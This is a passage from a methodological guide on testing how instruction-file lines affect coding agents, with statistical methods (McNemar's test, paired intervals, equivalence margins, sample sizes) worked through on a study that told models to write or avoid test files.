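Every arm should use the same model, harness release, effort setting, tools, starting copy of the project, and limits on time, turns and cost. The starting copy should contain no later commits that the agent could copy the real fix from.

Limits need particular care because many instructions make agents do more. Liu and colleagues gave one model, GLM-5.3 flash, 100 turns to build a circuit simulator, and the simulator handled none of ten test circuits. With 200 turns, the model passed the task. An instruction such as "be thorough" can lower the success rate by making agents run out of turns. Those failures are real if the same limit applies in daily use, but a looser limit might reverse the result. The log should record how every run ended, so that readers can check whether one arm had more runs that ended at a limit.

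Software may accept a setting without applying it. Liu and colleagues set a cap on output length for the same model and later discovered that the provider had silently ignored it, so the early runs had no cap. Checking the longest outputs in a few trial runs would expose this kind of error.

Runs also fail for reasons unrelated to the agent. Liu and colleagues excluded 37 of the 215 runs in the main part of their study because they ended in gateway or quota errors. Khatri left three runs out of the success rates because a crash or timeout had prevented a valid evaluation. Excluding runs interrupted by an outage is reasonable, but a timeout may occur because an instruction made the agent work longer. A safe rule is to repeat any run interrupted by an outage, in any arm, and to count a run that exceeded its limits as a failure.

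All arms should run over the same period, with their order shuffled within each task. Otherwise a change at the provider, a temporary slowdown, or a developer's change to the built-in instructions between releases can look like an effect of the instruction being tested. Khatri ran the first repeat for Claude Code on a local machine and the other two on a server. Within each repeat, all arms ran on the same machine, so the switch was unlikely to distort the comparison. With the first repeat left out, every difference between arms stayed within 3.3 points.

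Each task needs several runs in each arm, because with only one run in each, a difference on that task could be due to luck. The number of tasks and runs depends on the size of effect that matters and is worked out as part of the analysis.

### Record what the agent did

A process measure is useful only if it counts the same thing in every run. Khatri's screening program classed a task as demanding if the agent took at least 30 turns. But Codex records exactly one completed turn per session, however much work it does, so the program classed every Codex task as trivial. It dropped eight tasks on which the agent had made 18 to 51 tool calls and worked for 410 to 1,220 seconds. Khatri recovered them by counting tool calls instead. A measure that has the same value in every run, as turns did for Codex, is probably broken.

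Khatri treats tool calls, completion time and output tokens as comparable between agents, but cache tokens as specific to one agent. Even tool call counts should be compared with caution, because one command can do several things. In the study by Gloaguen and colleagues, Claude Code took 54.4 steps per SWE-bench Lite task without an instruction file and Codex with GPT-5.2 took 12.5, though their success rates differed by only about three percentage points. Liu and colleagues found that one Claude model averaged 20.8 turns per task and another 74.1, because the first wrote whole modules at a time. Comparing experimental arms that use the same agent avoids most of this problem, but it can return if the instruction leads the agent to combine more commands into each call.

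To count similar actions together, Gloaguen and colleagues mapped the tools of three agents onto common classes.

| Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | sed | sed, edit |
| Write | apply_patch | write_file |
| Grep (search) | grep, rg | grep |
| Read | cat | cat, read_file, search_file_content |
| TodoWrite (plan) | update_plan | todo_write |

Mapping commands to actions such as reading and editing makes it possible to count those actions, but it creates errors. The command sed can change a file or print part of it, so counting every sed call as an edit may misclassify some reads. Anyone testing whether agents follow the instruction "read before you edit" would need to separate the two uses.

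Tool names also aren't enough to tell what a shell command is for, since shell commands can do almost anything. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore had a model read each command and its output and label the main purpose in two to five words, such as "run tests". The model could create a new label only if no existing one fitted. This produced 334 labels, which the researchers merged into ten groups, including testing, searching, code quality, and managing dependencies. A command that runs the tests and then the style checker gets only one label, so the method undercounts whatever the model judges secondary.

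Models are less dependable when they classify whole trajectories. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) found almost no agreement on these classifications between judge models from different families. The paper instead proposes ProcGrep, a program that searches trajectories with exact rules, such as "at least one edit and no test run before submission". The study defined the right answer as whatever the exact rule matched, so ProcGrep scored a perfect 1.0, while the models it was compared with scored at most 0.28. This shows that models often miss a precisely defined pattern, but not that the pattern captures what a person means by "tested its work".

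Exact rules also depend on the labels they are applied to. Oderinwale reports that GPT-4 searched or read at least twice before its first edit in 21% of runs, and Claude 4 in 100%. By the same method, Claude 4 followed an edit with a test within five steps in 0% of runs. Claude 4 may have tested very rarely, or the labels may have missed tests that it started in an unusual way. A figure of exactly 0% or 100% is a good reason to check the labels by reading ten trajectories.

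It is best to use an exact rule to measure the behaviour that the instruction names, and model-written labels to find what else changed. Researchers should mix runs from all the arms before labelling, hide which arm each came from, and check a random sample of the labels by hand.

#### The manipulation check

A manipulation check tests whether the instruction changed the behaviour it was meant to change. Without one, an unchanged success rate could mean either that the behaviour doesn't help or that the agent never adopted it.

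The check should match the wording of the instruction. For "explore first", it is the number of relevant files the agent read before its first edit, since the total for the run would include files read later. For "run the full test suite before you finish", it is the share of runs with a full test run after the last edit. Most such checks need the trajectory. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026), a study of the instructions in 621 snapshots of instruction files, notes that the finished files don't show whether an agent obeyed "run the linter" (a program that checks code for style and simple errors).

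Some instructions apply only to some tasks. Huang and colleagues judge each rule as passed, failed or not applicable. For example, a rule about database changes should count as not applicable when the task involves no database. Otherwise, the compliance rate will depend on the mix of tasks.

Gloaguen and colleagues' counts of uv use are a good manipulation check, because agents almost never used uv unless the file mentioned it. Khatri's follow-up experiment is not a good check, although the paper calls it a "manipulation-validity probe". It measured only an outcome, whether failed tasks now passed, so a negative result could mean either that the agent ignored the file or that it followed the file and still failed. Khatri's counts of full test runs on opshin are much closer to a proper check.

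If the check shows no change, the experimenter should first confirm from the log that the text reached the model, then examine the arm without the instruction. An agent that already explores in 100% of runs, as Claude 4 did by Oderinwale's measure, can't explore in more of them. A few trial runs before the full experiment will reveal this. Runs in which the agent disobeyed should stay in the main comparison, because a user who adds the instruction will get such runs too.

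### Write the plan down before running

A comparison of this kind produces dozens of numbers, and some will differ between arms by chance. With 12 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level and no real differences, the probability of at least one "significant" result is 46%. Khatri specified 12 efficiency comparisons in advance and corrected for multiple comparisons. The plan should specify one main outcome measure and one manipulation check, and treat everything else as a source of ideas for the next test.

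It should also state the equivalence margin, which is the largest difference in success rate that researchers have agreed in advance to treat as unimportant. They need this margin to conclude that an instruction makes no practical difference, because a non-significant result alone isn't enough. Khatri's bounds differ between the two agents, which suggests that they reflect how precise the data were, whereas a margin should be based on what matters to the user.

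One way to choose the margin is to compare costs. Suppose an instruction adds $0.10 to each run and a failed run costs $5 of a developer's time. The instruction pays for itself if it raises the success rate by at least 0.10 / 5 = 2 percentage points. With a margin of 5 points, the team could declare the instruction unimportant and discard a gain worth more than twice its cost. A margin of 2 points matches the break-even point but requires a much larger experiment. If the team can't run one that large, it should state before the first run that the experiment can only detect large effects.

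A plan for the test-suite instruction might fit in a short table.

| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Instruction | "Run the full test suite before you finish", in AGENTS.md |
| Other arms | No added line; a neutral line of equal length |
| Main outcome | Share of runs in which all hidden tests pass |
| Manipulation check | Share of runs with a full test run after the last edit |
| Tasks | Those with mixed results in separate screening runs of this agent, plus 20 easy tasks to detect harm |
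| Limits | Two hours and $6 per run; a run that reaches either counts as failed |
| Exclusions | Provider outages only, each followed by a rerun |
| Equivalence margin | 2 points |
| Main comparison | Instruction against no added line |

The plan should be dated and stored somewhere that records later edits, such as the project's repository. If the team changes the plan after seeing results, it should report both the original and the change.

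## Analysing the result, with a worked example

In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) told two models to write new tests and two others not to. They also published how many tasks each model gained and lost, so readers can redo the analysis step by step.

### The experiment

The tasks were the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened set of real bug reports from 12 Python projects. A fix succeeds if it passes hidden tests. All four models ran in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is the command line. Its standard prompt contains one sentence about testing: "Test edge cases to ensure your fix is robust."

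For GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, the researchers added an instruction to write at least one new test file that runs. For Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, they removed the standard sentence and added an instruction not to write any new test files or scripts. Each model attempted each task once with its revised prompt. For the other arm, the researchers downloaded standard-prompt runs from the benchmark's public leaderboard.

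The manipulation check here is whether a run created a test file. The figures for the revised prompt come from adding up the published counts.

| Model | Instruction | Runs with a new test file, standard prompt | Runs with a new test file, revised prompt | Tasks that switched as asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 2.4% | 95.6% | 93.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 62.0% | 97.8% | 36.8% |
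| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 97.6% | 30.2% | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 88.4% | 14.6% | 74.6% |

All four models changed their behaviour in the intended direction. Gemini already wrote test files in most runs without the instruction and did so in nearly all runs with it, so its 36.8% doesn't necessarily mean it followed the instruction poorly. Kimi followed instructions least often, still writing test files in 30% of its runs when instructed not to.

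The next table shows the number of solved tasks and the average tokens per task.

| Model | Tasks solved, standard prompt | Tasks solved, revised prompt | Change in solved tasks | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 359 | 359 | 0 | +9.0% | +19.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 371 | 366 | −5 | −3.7% | −1.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 317 | 304 | −13 | −49.0% | −43.1% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 300 | 291 | −9 | −32.9% | −14.0% |

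Gemini's change in token use could be due to chance, but the changes for the other three models are statistically significant. The agent using Kimi also called the model about 30 times per task instead of 47.

The agents seem to have used their test files largely to look at what the program was doing, which affects how to read these results. Chen and colleagues examined the files that five models wrote in the runs with the standard prompt. These included three of the four models in the experiment; the fourth, GPT-5.2, had written too few files to include. The files held 44,196 statements that print a value from the running program and 8,796 assertions, which check a condition and raise an error if it is false. For example, `print(result)` displays a result for the agent to judge, while `assert result == expected` checks it automatically.

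The instruction to Kimi and DeepSeek therefore removed a convenient way to inspect the program as well as a way to check it. Both models could still run the project's existing tests or type a short check into the command line, and the researchers' count of test files leaves out such checks. The manipulation check shows that the two models wrote fewer test files, but they may not have reduced their testing by as much.

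### Pairing the results task by task

Because both arms attempted the same 500 tasks, each task is a comparison of the two prompts. A gain is a task the agent solved only with the revised prompt, and a loss is one it solved only with the standard prompt.

| Model | Solved in both arms | Gains | Losses | Solved in neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 332 | 27 | 27 | 114 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 349 | 17 | 22 | 112 |
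| Kimi K2 Thinking | 261 | 43 | 56 | 140 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 243 | 48 | 57 | 152 |

The gains and losses together are the discordant pairs. McNemar's test uses only these, because every other task had the same result in both arms. If the instruction has no effect on the overall success rate, a discordant task is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a fair coin toss. The test calculates the probability that the same number of tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed gains and losses.

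GPT-5.2's 54 discordant tasks split evenly, which gives the highest possible p-value, 1. Kimi's 99 discordant tasks split 43 to 56, and 99 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 23% of the time. Chen and colleagues ran four such tests and corrected for multiple testing with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by four and so raised Kimi's from 0.23 to 0.91. Even without the correction, a significant result would have required a split of about 39 gains to 60 losses.

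McNemar's test doesn't show how large the difference might be. For that, one needs a confidence interval. With *n* tasks, the difference in success rate and its standard error are

difference = (gains − losses) / *n*

standard error = √(gains + losses − (gains − losses)² / *n*) / *n*.

For GPT-5.2, the difference is 0 and the standard error is √54 / 500, or 1.47 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±2.9 points.

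For Kimi, the difference is −13 / 500, or −2.6 points. The standard error is √(99 − 169/500) / 500, or 1.99 points, so the 95% interval is −2.6 ± 3.9, from 6.5 points worse to 1.3 points better. Chen and colleagues repeatedly resampled the tasks and got an interval from −6.4 to +1.2, so the simple formula is good enough here. It fails when there are very few discordant pairs. With none, it would give an interval of zero width, however few tasks there were.

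Ignoring the pairing and treating GPT-5.2's two sets of runs as separate samples would widen the interval to ±5.6 points, nearly twice the paired width. Both arms tend to solve the easy tasks and fail the hard ones, and a paired analysis removes this shared variation. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared the two methods on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. The unpaired formula typically required 2.15 times as many test questions as the paired one.

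The same applies to the invented example of 100 tasks, where the agent solved 60 in each arm and the unpaired interval was ±14 points. If there were 15 gains and 15 losses, the paired interval would be ±10.7 points.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

None of the four differences in success is statistically significant. There is fairly good evidence that any effect on GPT-5.2 is small, but not for Kimi, where the interval includes a loss of 6.5 points, or about 32 of the 500 tasks. With as many discordant tasks as Kimi had, a true loss of 3 points would be significant only about a third of the time in an experiment of this size.

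The usual way to test for equivalence within a chosen margin is to run two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. One tests whether the data rule out a loss as large as the margin, and the other does the same for a gain. Both tests pass when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% because each test leaves out 5% at one end.

Liu and Han (2026) used this method in *What Does a Harness Buy?* to compare three harnesses, with margins of 2, 3 and 5 points. Applying the same margins to Chen and colleagues' data gives these results.

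| Model | Difference in points | 95% interval | 90% interval | Smallest margin that holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0 | −2.9 to +2.9 | −2.4 to +2.4 | 3 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −1.0 | −3.4 to +1.4 | −3.1 to +1.1 | 5 points |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | −2.6 | −6.5 to +1.3 | −5.9 to +0.7 | None |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | −1.8 | −5.8 to +2.2 | −5.2 to +1.6 | None |

GPT-5.2's two arms are equivalent within 3 points but not within 2. Kimi's are not equivalent even within 5. Chen and colleagues did not set a margin in advance, so these results illustrate the method and are not a planned test of equivalence. They do say that the intervals for Kimi and DeepSeek still include "potentially meaningful decreases".

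Together, the two models that were told not to write tests had 91 gains and 113 losses over 1,000 pairs, a difference of −2.2 points with a 95% interval of about ±2.8. This is still compatible with no effect, but it would be unwise to assume that the large reduction in tokens came without worse outcomes.

Much larger experiments can give a more informative null result. *Change2Task* (2026) compares coding tasks from projects' histories with versions generated by its own method. In 2,400 pairs of runs, agents solved 133 tasks only in the original version and 135 only in the generated one. The difference was 0.08 points, with a 95% interval from −1.25 to +1.42, which would fall within a 2-point margin. However, the interval may be too narrow, because it treats the pairs as independent when they come from repeated attempts at only 200 tasks.

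### How many tasks a comparison needs

The number of tasks needed depends on the difference one wants to detect and on the share of tasks, *d*, that will be discordant. With *n* tasks, the standard error of the difference is approximately √(*d* / *n*). This approximation omits a term that subtracts the squared difference, which is usually too small to matter.

A result is significant at the 5% level if the observed difference is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed one would fall short half the time. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, the true difference must be larger by another 0.84 standard errors, making 2.8 in total:

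difference = 2.8 × √(*d* / *n*).

Squaring both sides and rearranging gives

*n* ≈ 7.84 × *d* / difference².

The formula uses the difference as a proportion, so 2 percentage points is 0.02. The table applies the formula to the share of discordant tasks for GPT-5.2 (54 of 500) and Kimi (99 of 500).

| True difference to detect | Tasks needed if 10.8% are discordant | Tasks needed if 19.8% are discordant |
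|---|---|---|
| 2 points | about 2,100 | about 3,900 |
| 3 points | about 940 | about 1,700 |
| 5 points | about 340 | about 620 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many tasks. With 500 tasks, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 5.6 for Kimi, so it was too small to be a good test for a 2-point effect.

The same difference is easier to detect when there are fewer discordant pairs. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about videos, gives an example in which a gain of 3.0 points is stronger evidence than a gain of 3.5 points on the same number of questions, because the systems behind the 3.0-point gain disagreed much less often.

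Someone planning an experiment doesn't know the discordant share, but can get a first estimate by running the arm without the instruction twice on a few dozen tasks, since even runs with the same setup differ on some tasks. The real share may be higher if the instruction helps on some tasks and hurts on others.

Showing equivalence takes slightly more tasks than detecting a difference as large as the margin. If the instruction has no effect, an 80% chance of passing both one-sided tests requires about 8.56 × *d* / margin² tasks. A team that uses a 2-point margin and expects 10.8% of tasks to be discordant would need about 2,300 tasks.

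### More tasks or more repeats

Few teams have 2,000 suitable tasks, but they can run each task several times. This helps by averaging out random variation between runs of the same task. The result still depends on which tasks are in the sample, because an instruction may help more with some tasks than with others.

With *r* runs of each task in each arm, the squared standard error of the average difference is

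(*V* + *L* / *r*) / *n*,

where *V* is the variance of the instruction's true effect across tasks and *L* is the part due to luck. With one run per arm, *V* + *L* is roughly the discordant share. Adding tasks reduces both parts, while adding repeats reduces only the second.

Suppose luck accounts for 16 of Kimi's 19.8 percentage points of discordant tasks. Detecting a 3-point difference would then take about 1,700 tasks with one run of each per arm, or about 800 tasks with three. The three-run plan would increase the total from 1,700 runs per arm to roughly 2,400. With 500 tasks, detecting the same difference would take nine runs of each task per arm. A 2-point difference could not be detected with 500 tasks, no matter how many times the agent repeated them.

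Bjarnason and colleagues reached a different result because they asked a narrower question, whether one version of an agent does better on a particular set of 500 tasks. They calculated that nine passes through those tasks are enough to detect a 2-point gain. *V* drops out of that calculation, and only luck matters. That may be enough for a leaderboard, but a team deciding whether to keep an instruction wants to know how it will affect future tasks.

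In Khatri's simulation of an experiment with 17 tasks, going from three repeats to ten raised the chance of detecting a 15-point effect from 13% to 58%. Khatri writes that adding repeats "barely helps", which understates a fourfold improvement. But 58% is still well below the usual target of 80%, and an experiment that often misses a 15-point effect is no use for detecting the much smaller effects that most instructions probably have. Khatri is right that a larger study should add tasks first.

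When each task is run several times, the unit of analysis should still be the task, because counting three runs of one task as three separate tasks would overstate the evidence. For each task, the analyst averages the results within each arm and subtracts one average from the other. The standard error is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √*n*, where *n* is the number of tasks.

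### Gains and losses between identical runs

GPT-5.2 gained 27 tasks and lost 27, but this doesn't establish that writing tests helped with some tasks and hurt on others. An agent also gains and loses tasks when it runs twice with the same prompt, and the experiment has no such repeated runs to compare with.

Other studies from 2026 have measured this variation directly. Liu and Han reran seven models on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found that a typical rerun changed the result on 13% of them. In *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable*, Wei, Wu and colleagues reran a web-browsing agent on 224 tasks, and the result changed on 12.1% to 14.3% of them. In *MultiVerse*, a benchmark of everyday tasks that require tools, the figure is about 21%.

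Bjarnason and colleagues' results imply a similar amount of change. They report a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between identical passes through 500 tasks, about what we would expect if 22% of tasks changed outcome from one pass to the next.

The 10.8% of tasks that changed for GPT-5.2 look like ordinary variation between runs. The 19.8% for Kimi and 21.0% for DeepSeek are also within the range that other researchers have found between identical runs. The comparison is rough because the share of tasks that change depends heavily on the agent and the tasks. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, about half of the tasks that the agent could solve in more than one of its set-ups changed between identical runs, compared with 2.9% of the rest. An agent with many borderline tasks will therefore have many discordant pairs under any instruction.

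Chen and colleagues' data allow another rough check. On the 160 tasks where Kimi did not switch from writing test files to writing none, 16% of the results changed, compared with 21% on the 340 tasks where it did switch. For DeepSeek, the figures were 22% and 21%. Many results changed, then, even where the agent's use of test files had not. This comparison does not isolate the effect of chance, because the tasks in these groups may differ in other ways and all of the revised runs used the new prompt.

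A better design runs each arm at least twice. If two runs from different arms disagree on no more tasks than two runs from the same arm, there is no sign that the instruction affects particular tasks. *MultiVerse* provides an example that varies the harness instead of the instruction. Two runs with different harnesses disagreed on about 25% of tasks, 3 points more than two runs with the same harness, so most of the disagreement would have occurred even if the harness had stayed the same.

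The second run of each arm also shows whether the same tasks are again solved only with the instruction. Liu and Han found that the tasks only one harness solved in the first run differed from those only it solved in the next. If the gains from an instruction also change between runs, there is little point in studying them individually for clues about where the instruction helps.

Overall success rates also vary between runs, much more for some agents than for others. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, ran one unchanged agent three times on 200 tasks and got success rates of 78.0%, 71.5% and 76.0%. *Chronos Enables Code Agents to Reason over Software Evolution* (2026) reports five runs on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with success rates between 79.6% and 80.6%. Part of that stability may be luck. The five results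 had a standard deviation of 0.37 points, but with so few runs the true value could be as high as 1.1.

Wei and colleagues investigated why runs still vary when the model chooses its tokens without randomness. Their runs differed because the browser assigned new ID numbers to parts of a web page each time, the provider's servers handled requests differently, and the websites changed as the agent used them.

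Process measures need the same comparison. In Hu and colleagues' repeated runs, the average cost of a task varied by 2% to 8% (standard deviation divided by the mean). Counts of particular habits, such as rerunning a test without changing the code, varied by 16% on average and by up to 44%. Claude Code cost $0.60 per task in one run and $0.52 in another, with nothing changed.

This makes some of Chen and colleagues' token results more reliable than others. The halving of Kimi's input tokens is much too large to be this kind of variation. The 9% increase in GPT-5.2's input tokens is less certain. Its 95% interval, from about 2% to 16%, reflects variation between tasks but does not account for anything that affected a whole run, such as a change at the provider. The 20% increase in GPT-5.2's output tokens is better evidence that the instruction made the model do more.

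A team that tests an instruction on a single task of its own has an even harder problem. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on one task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. The quality of the result varied more between identical runs than between the averages of the six combinations. When they compared two combinations on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Reliably telling the agents apart would have taken 39 to 113 runs of each.

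### Other differences between the arms

Chen and colleagues ran each prompt only once per task. The runs with the standard prompt came from the leaderboard, so more than the wording changed. All the revised runs used release 1.17.2 of mini-SWE-agent. The leaderboard runs used the same release for GPT-5.2, but 1.17.1 for Kimi and DeepSeek and 1.15.0 for Gemini. Some requests also reached the models through a different service. The researchers therefore do not attribute the differences to the prompts alone.

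Conn (2026), in *DeltaSelect*, cites a public benchmark on which changing only the harness moved one model's score by 2.8 points and another's by 5.1. Moving from one minor release of a harness to the next probably has a much smaller effect. But a new release can change how much work the agent does even when it doesn't change how often the agent succeeds. Liu and Han cite a study in which token use nearly doubled over 35 consecutive releases of one harness, without a significant gain in score.

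The choice of models may also have made the revised prompts look slightly worse. Chen and colleagues chose the highest-ranked model from each family on the leaderboard and used the same leaderboard runs as the baseline. Because of regression to the mean, a new run would tend to score a little lower even with the original prompt. This bias is probably small, but the losses were also small, at 5, 9 and 13 tasks.

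These problems cast little doubt on the main process result, since a minor release is unlikely to both halve Kimi's token use and eliminate test files from most of its runs. They matter more for the success rate, where a shift of one or two points would change the interpretation. Rerunning the standard prompt alongside the revised one would have removed the difference in releases and the bias from the leaderboard. The 2,000 revised runs cost about $1,600, and the new baseline would have cost somewhat more, because Kimi and DeepSeek use more tokens when they are free to write tests.

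## Whether the extra work caused the result

Even when an instruction changes both the process and the outcome, the extra work may not have caused the change in outcome. Comparing runs where agents did more work with runs where they did less can't show whether it did, because agents don't choose at random when to work harder. Chen and colleagues counted how often six models ran test files that the models had written themselves. The average was 6.45 times per unsolved task and 4.82 times per solved one. Hard tasks probably explain the difference, since they make agents both test more and fail more, so it is not good evidence that testing leads to failure or that agents should be told to test less. Chen and colleagues say that the comparison does not estimate a causal effect.

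### Hard tasks draw more work and fail more often

Suppose an agent attempts 200 tasks, half easy and half hard. A run is "busy" if the agent ran its tests many times and "quiet" otherwise. These invented figures show how many runs succeeded.

| Tasks | Quiet runs solved | Busy runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 68 of 80 (85%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Hard | 4 of 20 (20%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All | 72 of 100 (72%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |

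In this example, extra testing raises the success rate by 5 percentage points on easy tasks and 10 on hard ones. Yet runs with extra testing succeed 30 points less often overall, because most of them are attempts at hard tasks. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. Weighting easy and hard tasks equally removes it, and runs with extra testing then succeed 60% of the time, compared with 52.5% for runs without it.

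Real runs show how closely the amount of work follows difficulty. Oderinwale compared two harnesses, SWE-agent and Agentless, on 289 tasks. SWE-agent averaged 20.4 steps on tasks that both solved and 36.8 on tasks that neither solved. Agentless follows a fixed routine and took 13 steps on every task, so its step count can't be used to predict which tasks it will solve. It still solved 117 tasks, compared with 69 for SWE-agent.

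*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) found that failed runs were consistently longer than successful ones, but did not control for task difficulty. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) tried to control for it, using 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 tasks. Every agent took 14% to 112% more steps on the tasks it failed than on those it solved. The study then compared different agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not. The agents that succeeded took more steps on average (44.0) than those that failed (39.6).

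The reversal is good evidence that difficulty distorts the usual comparison, but not that extra steps help, because the agents that solved a task and the agents that failed it were running different models. Newer models tend to take more steps and solve more tasks. In Oderinwale's data, Claude 3 Opus averaged 17.1 steps and solved 11.7% of its tasks, while Claude 4 averaged 64.8 steps in the same harness and solved 59.0%. Claude 3 Opus would be unlikely to reach that rate just by taking 48 more steps.

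Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that the kind of work matters more than the amount. Agents that made a later first edit tended to solve more tasks (a rank correlation of 0.68), as did agents that spent more of their steps on checking (0.50). These are also comparisons between agents, so the same objection applies. One agent spent 0.1% of its steps on checking and still solved over 78% of the tasks.

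With so few models to compare, the conclusion can depend on which ones are chosen. In Chen and colleagues' data, GPT-5.2 wrote test files on 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8%. Test files look harmful when it is compared with Kimi K2 Thinking, which wrote them on 97.6% of tasks and solved 63.4%, but slightly helpful when it is compared with Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote them on 83.6% and solved 74.4%.

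Comparing runs of one model on one task removes both problems, but an early mistake can still make a run both longer and more likely to fail. *Re²* (2026) drew 128 answers to each problem from the same model and found that longer reasoning was less accurate, even within a single problem. According to the paper's case analysis, the cause was usually an early mistake, such as starting down the wrong solution path. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) likewise found that shorter answers to the same question were generally more accurate, and that the share of failed steps predicted accuracy more consistently than length did. Both papers studied written reasoning, but a coding agent that misreads a bug early on could easily run more tests as a result, and telling it to run fewer would not correct the misreading.

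### When work and success rise together

The opposite mistake is to assume that extra work caused success because the two rose together. In *SynPlanResearch-R1*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer research questions using a web search tool and a page-reading tool. A model first learned from example trajectories produced by a larger model following random plans of three to eight tool calls. It then practised on questions, with a reward for correct, properly formatted answers. The researchers tested it after 20, 40, 60 and 80 practice steps. Tool calls and accuracy rose together, and training methods that led to more calls also led to higher accuracy.

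However, the model may also have become better at writing queries, judging sources and phrasing answers between checkpoints. Anything else that grew steadily during training would correlate with accuracy in the same way. The training methods also differed in their example trajectories and in how varied the model's actions were.

Other experiments in the paper give more direct evidence about the cause. Cutting the limit on tool-calling turns from eight to six lowered the average score on multi-step questions from 0.650 to 0.624, which suggests that the calls contributed. Keeping the limit at eight but making the model's practice attempts less random lowered the score more, to 0.592. When the researchers left out the cues that had prompted longer searches in the example trajectories, scores fell on three of four sets of questions but rose from 0.475 to 0.511 on the fourth, a set of graduate-level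 science questions. More calls probably explain some of the improvement, but not all of it.

Researchers can better test whether extra work causes success by setting the amount of work directly. In *You Know What I Mean*, Fuchs, Katz and Goldberg (2026) gave agents chat messages such as "this looks like the fix we discussed" and asked them to find the GitHub item the speaker meant. On 280 of these tasks, they varied how many tool calls one model, Gemini 3 Flash, could make. It succeeded on 23.2% of tasks with a limit of one call, 63.9% with six and 73.9% with sixteen. Because the researchers set the limit, task difficulty could not affect it, and allowing more calls clearly raised success.

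Even the result with limited calls doesn't show that telling an agent to make more calls would help. The limit blocked calls the model would have made on its own, whereas an instruction may add calls it would otherwise have left out as unnecessary. When Gemini 3 Flash succeeded with a limit of ten, it used about six more calls on average than the successful model that used the fewest. Claude Opus 4.7, running in Claude Code, solved almost as much of the full set as Gemini (63.3% against 67.0%) with far fewer calls per task (3.9 against 10.5).

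### Treating the instruction as encouragement

An experimenter can tell an agent to write tests but usually can't make it do so. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients, and *Identifying culture as cause* illustrates their solution with a headache pill. Researchers send a daily reminder to take the pill to some people chosen at random. People who take the pill may differ from those who don't in many ways, such as how bad their headaches are, but people who get the reminder differ from the others only by chance. The reminder is a "randomised encouragement", and an instruction to an agent can serve as one too.

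This design yields two different effects. The effect of being instructed is the difference in success rate between the arms, counting every run whether or not the agent obeyed. The effect of the behaviour is the difference that it made in the runs where the instruction changed it. Imbens and Angrist (1994) named this second quantity the local average treatment effect. The formula is

effect of the behaviour = effect of being instructed / net share of runs changed.

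The net share is the share of runs that show the behaviour with the instruction, minus the share that show it without. The formula works because an instruction that acts only through the behaviour can't affect the outcome of a run whose behaviour it doesn't change, so the whole difference in outcomes between the arms must come from the runs whose behaviour it did change.

In the invented example, suppose an instruction to test more makes all 200 runs busy. The agent now solves 90 easy tasks and 30 hard ones, for a total of 120, up from 114. The instruction therefore raises the solve rate by 6 / 200 = 3 percentage points. Half the runs changed from quiet to busy, so the extra testing raises the solve rate in those runs by 3 / 0.5 = 6 points.

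This matches the figures in the table. The success rate rose by 5 points in the 80 easy runs that changed, which is four more solved tasks, and by 10 points in the 20 hard ones, which is two more. That makes six more solved tasks in 100 changed runs, or 6 points. The formula gives the same result without requiring anyone to know which tasks were hard. The gain is smaller than the 7.5 points for all tasks because most of the runs that changed were on easy tasks, where testing helps less.

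The same calculation works for Chen and colleagues' experiment. With the instruction not to write test files, Kimi stopped writing them on 340 of the 500 tasks and started writing them on 3, a net change of 337, or 67.4%. Its success rate fell by 2.6 points. The effect of stopping is therefore −2.6 / 0.674 ≈ −3.9 points. Dividing the ends of the published interval, −6.4 and 1.2, by the same share gives an interval from about −9.5 to 1.8. This treats the net share as exact, which is good enough here because the change in success rate is much more uncertain.

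| Model | Change in behaviour | Net share changed | Effect of being instructed | Effect of the behaviour | 95% interval for the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Started writing test files | 93.2% | 0.0 points | 0.0 points | −3.0 to 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Started writing test files | 35.8% | −1.0 | −2.8 | −9.5 to 3.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Stopped writing test files | 67.4% | −2.6 | −3.9 | −9.5 to 1.8 |
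| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Stopped writing test files | 73.8% | −1.8 | −2.4 | −7.9 to 3.0 |

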